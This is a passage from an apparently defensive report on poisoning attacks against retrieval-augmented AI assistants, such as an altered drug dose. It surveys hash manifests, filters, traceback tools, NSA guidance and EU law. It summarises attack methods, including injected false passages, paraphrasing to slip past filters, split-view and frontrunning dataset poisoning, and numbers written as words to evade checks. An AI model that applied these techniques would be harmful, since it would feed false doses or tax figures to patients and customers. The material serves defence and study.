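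### Hash pinning and who may approve a new hash

A hash detects even small changes. Changing one digit in a document changes about half of the 256 bits in its standard SHA-256 hash, as would replacing the whole text. An organization can record the hash of each approved document in a list, often called a manifest. The program that builds the search index then recomputes each document's hash and rejects any document that doesn't match the manifest. All 20 altered documents would have failed this check.

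A legitimate correction also changes the hash, so somebody has to be able to approve new hashes, and the protection depends on who that is. If the insider who edits a dose can also edit the manifest, hash pinning only adds a second step to the attack. If a script rebuilds the manifest whenever a file changes, it approves every edit. The organization has to keep the manifest where the people who edit the documents can't change it, and a second person has to approve each new entry.

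The approver also needs to see what changed. Two hashes show only that a file is different, so an approver who sees nothing else has no reason to refuse. In the earlier example of a table with 10,000 rows, a single hash for the whole file changes with every quarterly update, but a separate hash for each row would narrow the approval to the 301 rows whose doses had changed. At the 575 bytes per record that Kapelinski and Kreutz measured, signed records for all 10,000 rows would take up less than 6 MB.

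In *D-RAG*, Andersen, Avalos and colleagues propose dividing a knowledge base into subjects, each with its own community of experts who decide what to add. A member proposes new data together with its sources, the other members check the data against those sources, and the data is added only if at least 70% of the community approves. The system then records hashes of the data and the sources on a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite.

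This rule would stop a lone insider, as long as both new records and changes to existing ones need a vote. But it would be slow for a supplier that changes 300 doses every quarter. To prevent bias, D-RAG also hides who proposed an entry and how each member voted, which makes it harder to find out who proposed a false dose. Andersen and colleagues measured the system's speed and how well a language model ranked documents, but did not test whether the experts would notice a false entry.

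### A manifest tested on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) contains the most informative test of a hash manifest. For the test, He built an assistant on official British guidance for building regulations and wrote 150 questions about values the guidance specifies, such as the width of an escape stair. The assistant used LightRAG, which retrieves passages of text and builds a graph from the documents, with a short description of each item and relationship. LightRAG gives the model both the passages and the descriptions.

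Without a defense, adding five false passages per question produced the attacker's value for 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. He then tested three defenses in every combination:

- a filter that removed any passage from a document outside a manifest of hashes
- a check of the graph against a table of known values
- a language check that compared each answer with the text it cited

Six of the seven combinations met the target that He had set in advance. But every combination with the language check met it largely by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. The check also lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when there was no attack. In the main experiment, it never identified a contradiction and only flagged answers as unconfirmed.

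The manifest worked better. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main setup, though a variant with a different route through the graph lost 32 points. It stopped the false passages only because their documents were not on the list. He therefore argues that an attack success rate of zero is not evidence that a system can detect false information. The same applies to the outsiders in Patil's test, whose documents failed because they had no valid signature.

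In a follow-up experiment, He left a genuine amendment off the manifest, as might happen if an organization was slow to register it. The filter removed the amendment's passages, as it would have removed a forgery, because a hash can't distinguish a new rule from a false one. Yet the assistant's accuracy did not fall. The amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that He could measure. LightRAG had written those descriptions from the document without recording their source, and false text could reach the model the same way.

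For bundled data, a program therefore has to check the text that the model will read. A hash of the original dose table does not protect against someone altering the copy in the search index, or against the index containing a summary made from an earlier, false version.

### Comparing the numbers themselves

Patil has since rewritten the RAGShield paper around a different method. Kapelinski and Kreutz warn that the current version addresses a different problem from the first, so the results above don't apply to it. Xu and colleagues, whose survey cites the newer version, classify it as a check on numerical claims across sources and over time.

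The new version extracts each figure and labels it with what it refers to, such as the standard tax deduction for a single person. It then looks up the same label in a register of figures from other documents. If three sources give $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the program blocks the new document. A separate calendar lists when official figures normally change, and the program flags a change at any other time of year.

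Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five US tax agency publications. The program blocked all 430 altered figures, while an embedding-based check missed 82% of them. This approach handles the altered dose much better than a similarity band does, because 40 and 60 are different numbers.

The perfect score depends on how Patil chose the figures. The register contained 199 labels, and Patil altered only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 had no second source, so the main check would have had nothing to compare them with. Most rows in a dose table also lack a second source, because the table states each dose once. The publications also came from a single agency, so an error there could appear in all of them.

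Patil also tested attackers who knew how the program worked. They got 43 of 139 altered figures past it, all by writing the numbers in forms it did not recognize, such as words instead of digits. This would be harder in a dose table, where a validator can require every dose to be a number with a unit. The test for false alarms is less useful, because Patil ran the program on 100 general passages with no government figures for it to flag. A better test would be a season of real tax changes, when the first document with a new figure contradicts every older one.

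In practice, the pharmacy could apply this method by comparing its table with a second supplier's, as described earlier. This would also catch tampering by an insider with a valid key.

### Filters between the search and the model

Many other defenses leave the knowledge base alone and filter what the search returns. *TRIS* describes three such filters:

1. A second embedding model groups the retrieved passages, and the filter keeps only the largest group.
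2. A text comparison removes passages that begin by repeating the question, a common way to rank high in a search.
3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge and then rejects passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

The researchers used PoisonedRAG's method to add five false passages for each of 100 questions from three question sets. The recommended setup always runs the first two filters and runs the third only when they disagree.

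| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers with TRIS, compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 2 points lower |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 16 points lower |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 6 points lower |

Attackers who knew about the filters did better, succeeding on 32% of Natural Questions when they paraphrased the question instead of repeating it. Using the third filter on every question cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer.

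All of these tests used added passages rather than altered ones. A row with an altered dose would probably pass all three filters. The first would treat it like the original row because it sits in almost the same place. The second looks for passages that repeat the question, which this row doesn't do. The third keeps a passage when the model is uncertain, as it often would be about a dose.

The third filter at least compares the claims in two texts, which an embedding can't do reliably. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the retrieved documents. Its program splits them into claims and links the claims using a language-inference model, which is trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. "The maximum dose is 40 mg" and "the maximum dose is 60 mg" have nearly identical embeddings, but this kind of model can detect the conflict.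 The method still needs a second document that gives the true dose.

Finding the conflict may not be enough either. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that models could detect contradictions in the retrieved text and still act on the false claim. In their system, one agent extracts the evidence, a second compares it across sources, and a third writes the answer without seeing the untrusted original text. On five question sets, this cut the attack success rate by 92.4% compared with an unprotected system. If the altered row is the only source, however, the second agent has nothing to compare it with, and the false dose would reach the third unchecked.

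These percentages don't show which defense is best. Xu and colleagues found no shared test for comparing defenses against the same attacks, and few studies included attackers who knew about the defense. They also found that only two of 56 defenses dealt with attacks on questions nobody had chosen in advance. An altered dose is such an attack, since it affects anyone who asks.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

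Some false entries will get past every check, and the operator then has to find them. Researchers have developed methods that trace a wrong answer back to the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces RAGForensics, which retrieves the passages behind a reported answer and asks a language model whether each one is poisoned. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) introduces RAGOrigin, which scores each passage on its search rank, its relevance to the question and its influence on the answer, and then separates the passages with suspicious scores from the rest.

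The second paper also shows that checking a passage's style does little to identify poisoned text. A filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability missed every poisoned passage in all nine attacks on Natural Questions.

Kapelinski and Kreutz designed RAGtrap for the same purpose, but it relies on records made in advance. When a passage enters the knowledge base, the program stores its hash and its source. An investigator can later look up the hash and read the source from the record, with no language model involved. They compared the three methods on 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned:

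| Method | Time per passage | Poisoned passages found | Clean passages wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGtrap | 0.00008 seconds | 99% traced to their source | Not comparable |
| RAGForensics | 1.7 seconds | 96% | 13% |
| RAGOrigin | 0.06 seconds | 100% | 1% |

RAGtrap is faster because it only looks up who supplied a passage that somebody already suspects. The lookup also needs the passage's exact text. When the researchers randomly rewrote half of the poisoned passages, as might happen if an investigator copied them from a chat log, RAGtrap traced only 50%. They advise operators to log the identifier of every passage used in an answer, so that investigators can fetch the stored text instead of relying on a copy.

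The records also let an operator remove everything from a compromised source. In a test with 206 documents that mixed clean and false passages, deleting whole documents removed 1,290 passages, 672 of which were clean. Deleting by source removed only the 618 false passages. That result was bound to be perfect, because the researchers had assigned all the false passages to one attacker and the clean ones to other sources.

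Deleting by source would be a poor remedy for a false dose. If an insider alters one row in a supplier's table of 10,000, deleting everything from that source would also remove 9,999 correct doses. RAGtrap also excludes changes to stored text, since anyone who can make them could have the same access as the trusted operator. Its records would still help detect such a change, because the altered row's hash would match none of them. A failed lookup on text taken directly from the knowledge base would mean that somebody had changed the row or added it outside the normal entry process.

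RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGtrap all start after somebody has questioned an answer or a passage. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a program meant to find the attacker's answer before the model gives it. TRACE measures which words in each retrieved passage most influence the model's output, and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in several passages. In tests with three models, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, and was faster on every model.

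Those detection rates come from a sensitive setting. A more balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. TRACE also has trouble distinguishing a coordinated attack from ordinary agreement. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE would probably miss an altered row, because only one passage contains the false dose and so no influential word repeats.

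Once a pharmacist has noticed that 60 mg is wrong, the bad row in a dose table is usually easy to find by searching for the medicine's name. The repository's history and the package's attestation show how the row got there, but not which users received the wrong dose. To identify those users, the application has to log each answer with the hash of every row it used. The operator can then search the log for the false row's hash and contact them.

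## Official guidance and law on the integrity of AI data

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on protecting AI data from tampering. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them, so it applies to reference datasets bundled with software. Much of the detailed advice, however, is written for data that will train a model.

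### What the agencies recommend

The NSA advises organizations to use authoritative sources where possible and to record where data came from and how it moved through the system. It also advises them to keep these records in a signed database that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. Someone who entered a false dose, for example, could not erase the record of it.

Hashes detect changes during storage and transmission. NSA recommends that organizations digitally sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. This would link the false dose to one person's key, but NSA does not ask for a second person to approve the revision, which the highest level of SLSA's Source Track requires.

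The opening of the recommendation on signatures mentions only data for training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters, so an organization that took it literally could leave a reference table unsigned. However, NSA recommends elsewhere that an organization sign a dataset when taking it in, which would include the table.

For access control, NSA advises organizations to classify data by its sensitivity and the protection it needs. A dose table would be easy to misclassify because published doses are not secret. An organization that thinks mainly about confidentiality might give the table its weakest controls, even though anyone who can edit it can change the advice patients receive.

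According to NSA, organizations that use other people's data must check that it is sound when it arrives and then prevent anyone, including insiders, from tampering with it. NSA suggests that they consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that the data is free from known compromise. A supplier could honestly certify a table with a false dose if nobody had noticed the error.

NSA also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. According to a description NSA quotes, they can't show whether the content is true.

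### Advice that assumes training data

The NSA's chapter on maliciously modified data mostly covers protecting a model during training. Some of the advice also works for a dose table shipped with software, but some would have no effect, and one measure could make an error harder to find.

| NSA's advice | How it helps in training | What it would do for a dose table |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies | Removes examples that differ sharply from the rest | Might catch an absurd dose, but probably not 60 mg |
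| Add more clean data | Outnumbers the false examples | Nothing, because the search can still retrieve the false row |
| Combine several models | False examples may affect only some of them | Little, because every model reads the same row |
| Remove near-duplicates | Stops repeated text from skewing the model | Could delete a second row that contradicts the false one |
| Compare sources and check facts | Finds false statements before training | Finds the false dose too |

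The NSA notes that adding clean data works only during training. The advice on near-duplicates needs the most care, because two rows that differ only in the dose are a warning that one is wrong. A program should send both rows to a pharmacist instead of deleting one.

NSA also advises operators to monitor a system's accuracy. It suggests that a slow decline usually means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt and dramatic one more likely means an attack. In the pharmacy example, a single altered dose would produce 180 wrong answers among 200,000, lowering overall accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, which is too little to stand out from ordinary variation.

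### The experiment behind the warning about web data

NSA's warning about datasets collected from the web comes largely from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), in which Carlini and colleagues studied datasets that pair image captions with links to the images. The images stay on other people's websites, so each user of the dataset downloads whatever is at the address at the time. If the owner of a site lets its domain expire, somebody else can buy the domain and replace the images. NSA calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different data.

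The researchers measured how many of the domains had expired and how often people downloaded the datasets. They found no one already using the attack. They concluded that a buyer of expired domains could control a modest fraction of a dataset.

The NSA estimates that gaining enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively would often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for some datasets, such as COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 0.01% of COYO-700M in 2022, or some 70,000 of its 700 million images.

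A second attack, frontrunning poisoning, relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month on a known schedule. An attacker can edit a page just before Wikipedia copies it, so the false text stays in the copy even if editors correct the page minutes later. NSA cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

For the first attack, the NSA recommends that the compiler publish a hash of every item and that users discard any item that doesn't match. For the second, it suggests copying pages in a random order or holding back recent edits until someone has reviewed them. It warns that review works only if the reviewers can recognize a malicious edit.

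A package normally contains the data itself instead of links, so nobody can alter an installed table by buying a domain. The first attack becomes possible again if a build program downloads the table from the web for every release. The second could affect any developer who copies figures from a public page just after somebody vandalizes it. The false figure goes into the release and stays there after the page is corrected. Checking the table against the live page a few days later would reveal the difference.

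### Signing datasets with OpenSSF Model Signing

NSA recommends signatures and provenance records but does not prescribe a file format for them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed one candidate, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that users can check that an AI model is the one its publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025.

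Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how a publisher signs a model. A program computes a hash for each of the model's files and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest, using either Sigstore or its own keys. OpenSSF states that this works for models of any format and size.

The scheme does not yet officially cover datasets. Google (2025) listed them among its future goals in April 2025, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* does the same. The manifest would still cover a dose table stored among a model's files, because the program hashes every file. It could probably cover a table on its own too. But the signature would protect only the file's contents. It would not record that the file is a table of doses, where the doses came from or who checked them.

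Google hopes to eventually add tamper-proof records about each item that both people and programs could read. It expects these records to automate much of the response to an attack. For reference data, they could help an operator find every product that contains a withdrawn table.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had built in the signing scheme by July 2025. The latest version of the signing library in May 2026 was still Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025 and labelled alpha. Neither fact shows how many publishers sign their models or whether anyone uses the scheme for reference tables.

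### Datasets in a component inventory

Developers can describe a dataset in a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both support this. SPDX has fields for how a dataset was collected and processed, its intended use, its known biases and how it is updated. CycloneDX has a component type for data, with fields for the data's owners, stewards and custodians.

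The pharmacy's table might have the following entry in CycloneDX. The details are invented.

| Information | Entry | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Adult dose limits | Component name |
| Version | 2026.4 | Component version |
| Source | Drug supplier's file for October 2026 | Supplier and external references |
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the table | Hashes |
| License | Supplier's commercial license | Licenses |
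| Person responsible | Head pharmacist | Data owner or steward |
| Approver of this version | Second pharmacist, October 14, 2026 | **No dedicated field** |
| Source checked for each dose | Product label and its date | **No field for single rows** |

The last two rows contain what an investigator would most want to know about a false dose. The data's owner may never have looked at this version, so naming the owner doesn't show who approved it. A project can add custom fields for both items, but other companies' programs won't be able to interpret them.

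In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif raises the different objection that both formats describe a model's history without cryptographic proof of it. The publisher therefore needs to sign the inventory, as with a manifest of hashes, and keep the signing key away from the people who edit the table.

### When the rules become binding

The NSA guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages government bodies, defense companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. A hospital or government department could still make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

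The European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act impose duties, but most of the relevant ones do not apply yet.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: product security and component inventories | December 11, 2027 |
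| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were generally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, therefore, only the reporting duty in the first row applies. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that this duty began on schedule.

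### Data poisoning in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, calls for measures against data poisoning "where appropriate" and describes data poisoning as an attack on the training data set. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A dose table that the model reads when it answers a question doesn't meet that definition, so the data poisoning provision doesn't cover it.

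Other parts of the article might cover poisoned reference data. The article lists attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. A false row is an input in the ordinary sense, but a model that repeats it accurately has done what its developer wanted. A better fit is the general requirement that systems resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act's introductory text supports this reading, because it mentions attacks on a system's "digital assets" as well as on its training data (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

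An outsider who broke in and changed a dose would be an unauthorized third party, but an employee with permission to edit the table might not be. Careless errors come under a separate requirement that a system be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it. The accuracy requirement covers wrong answers whatever their cause, but providers normally state accuracy as an overall figure, which one false dose would hardly change.

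The July regulation also requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and help they will give. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source license are exempt, so a volunteer who maintains a free dose table would not have to give the company information or help under this rule. The company would still have to meet Article 15.

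Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the figures in a reference table would probably not count as a design change. An older product could therefore receive new data for years without coming under Article 15, although products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

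The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, which may include the pharmacy assistant. A tax assistant sold for office computers is a clearer example of a product the Act covers. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the European Commission's guidance treats installed software as covered, but not software that customers only access remotely. The Act also covers remote services that an installed product needs in order to work.

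From December 2027, the company that sells the tax assistant will have several duties relevant to its reference data:

- It must take care that components from other suppliers, including free ones, don't compromise the product's security.
- It must protect stored data from changes that the user has not authorized, and report corruption.
- It must keep an inventory of components that includes at least the product's direct dependencies.

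The second duty would cover someone who altered the tax table on a customer's computer. It fits less well if the false threshold arrived in an official update, because the customer agreed to install it.

The inventory may not show the table. A table written by the company's own developers isn't a dependency, and if the table came inside another company's package, the inventory would list the package but not necessarily its data. The minimum inventory also leaves out dependencies of dependencies, where TanStack Intent can find agent skills.

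### Is a false record a vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Neither this definition nor the Act's list of essential requirements mentions false records, though the Act does protect the integrity of data. A wrong tax threshold is a flaw, but it does harm even if nobody exploits it, because it misleads any customer who asks about that tax. The Act also defines software as computer code, which suggests that it was written with faults in programs in mind.

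A weakness that let someone insert the false record could be a vulnerability, but the record itself probably is not. If the tax assistant accepted unsigned updates, for example, that would be a flaw in the product. A maintainer's stolen password is a less certain case, because the weakness is in the company's security rather than the product it sold.

The duty to report severe incidents covers tampering more clearly. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data. An attack that changed a threshold in the released tax table would probably meet this test, even if it left the code untouched. The company would have to send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. It would also have to inform the affected customers.

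A typing error that showed the same customers the same wrong threshold would probably not have to be reported. The company's own staff would have entered the figure and approved it in the usual way, so no protection would have failed.

The 24 hours may start later than customers expect. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a company aware once it has reached a reasonable degree of certainty through an initial assessment. A complaint about a wrong threshold would therefore not start the 24 hours by itself. The company would first have to compare the figure with the official one and find signs of tampering. The reporting website records when a company detected a severe incident but not when it became aware of it, so the company should keep its own record of the assessment. The guidance is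 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether a false threshold counts as a vulnerability affects how quickly customers get a correction. From December 2027, companies will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, release the fixes separately from new features where possible, and publish a description of what they fixed. If the threshold counts, its correction would go out as a security update, which Dependabot proposes without the usual three-day wait. Otherwise, these rules would let the company leave the correction until its next ordinary release.
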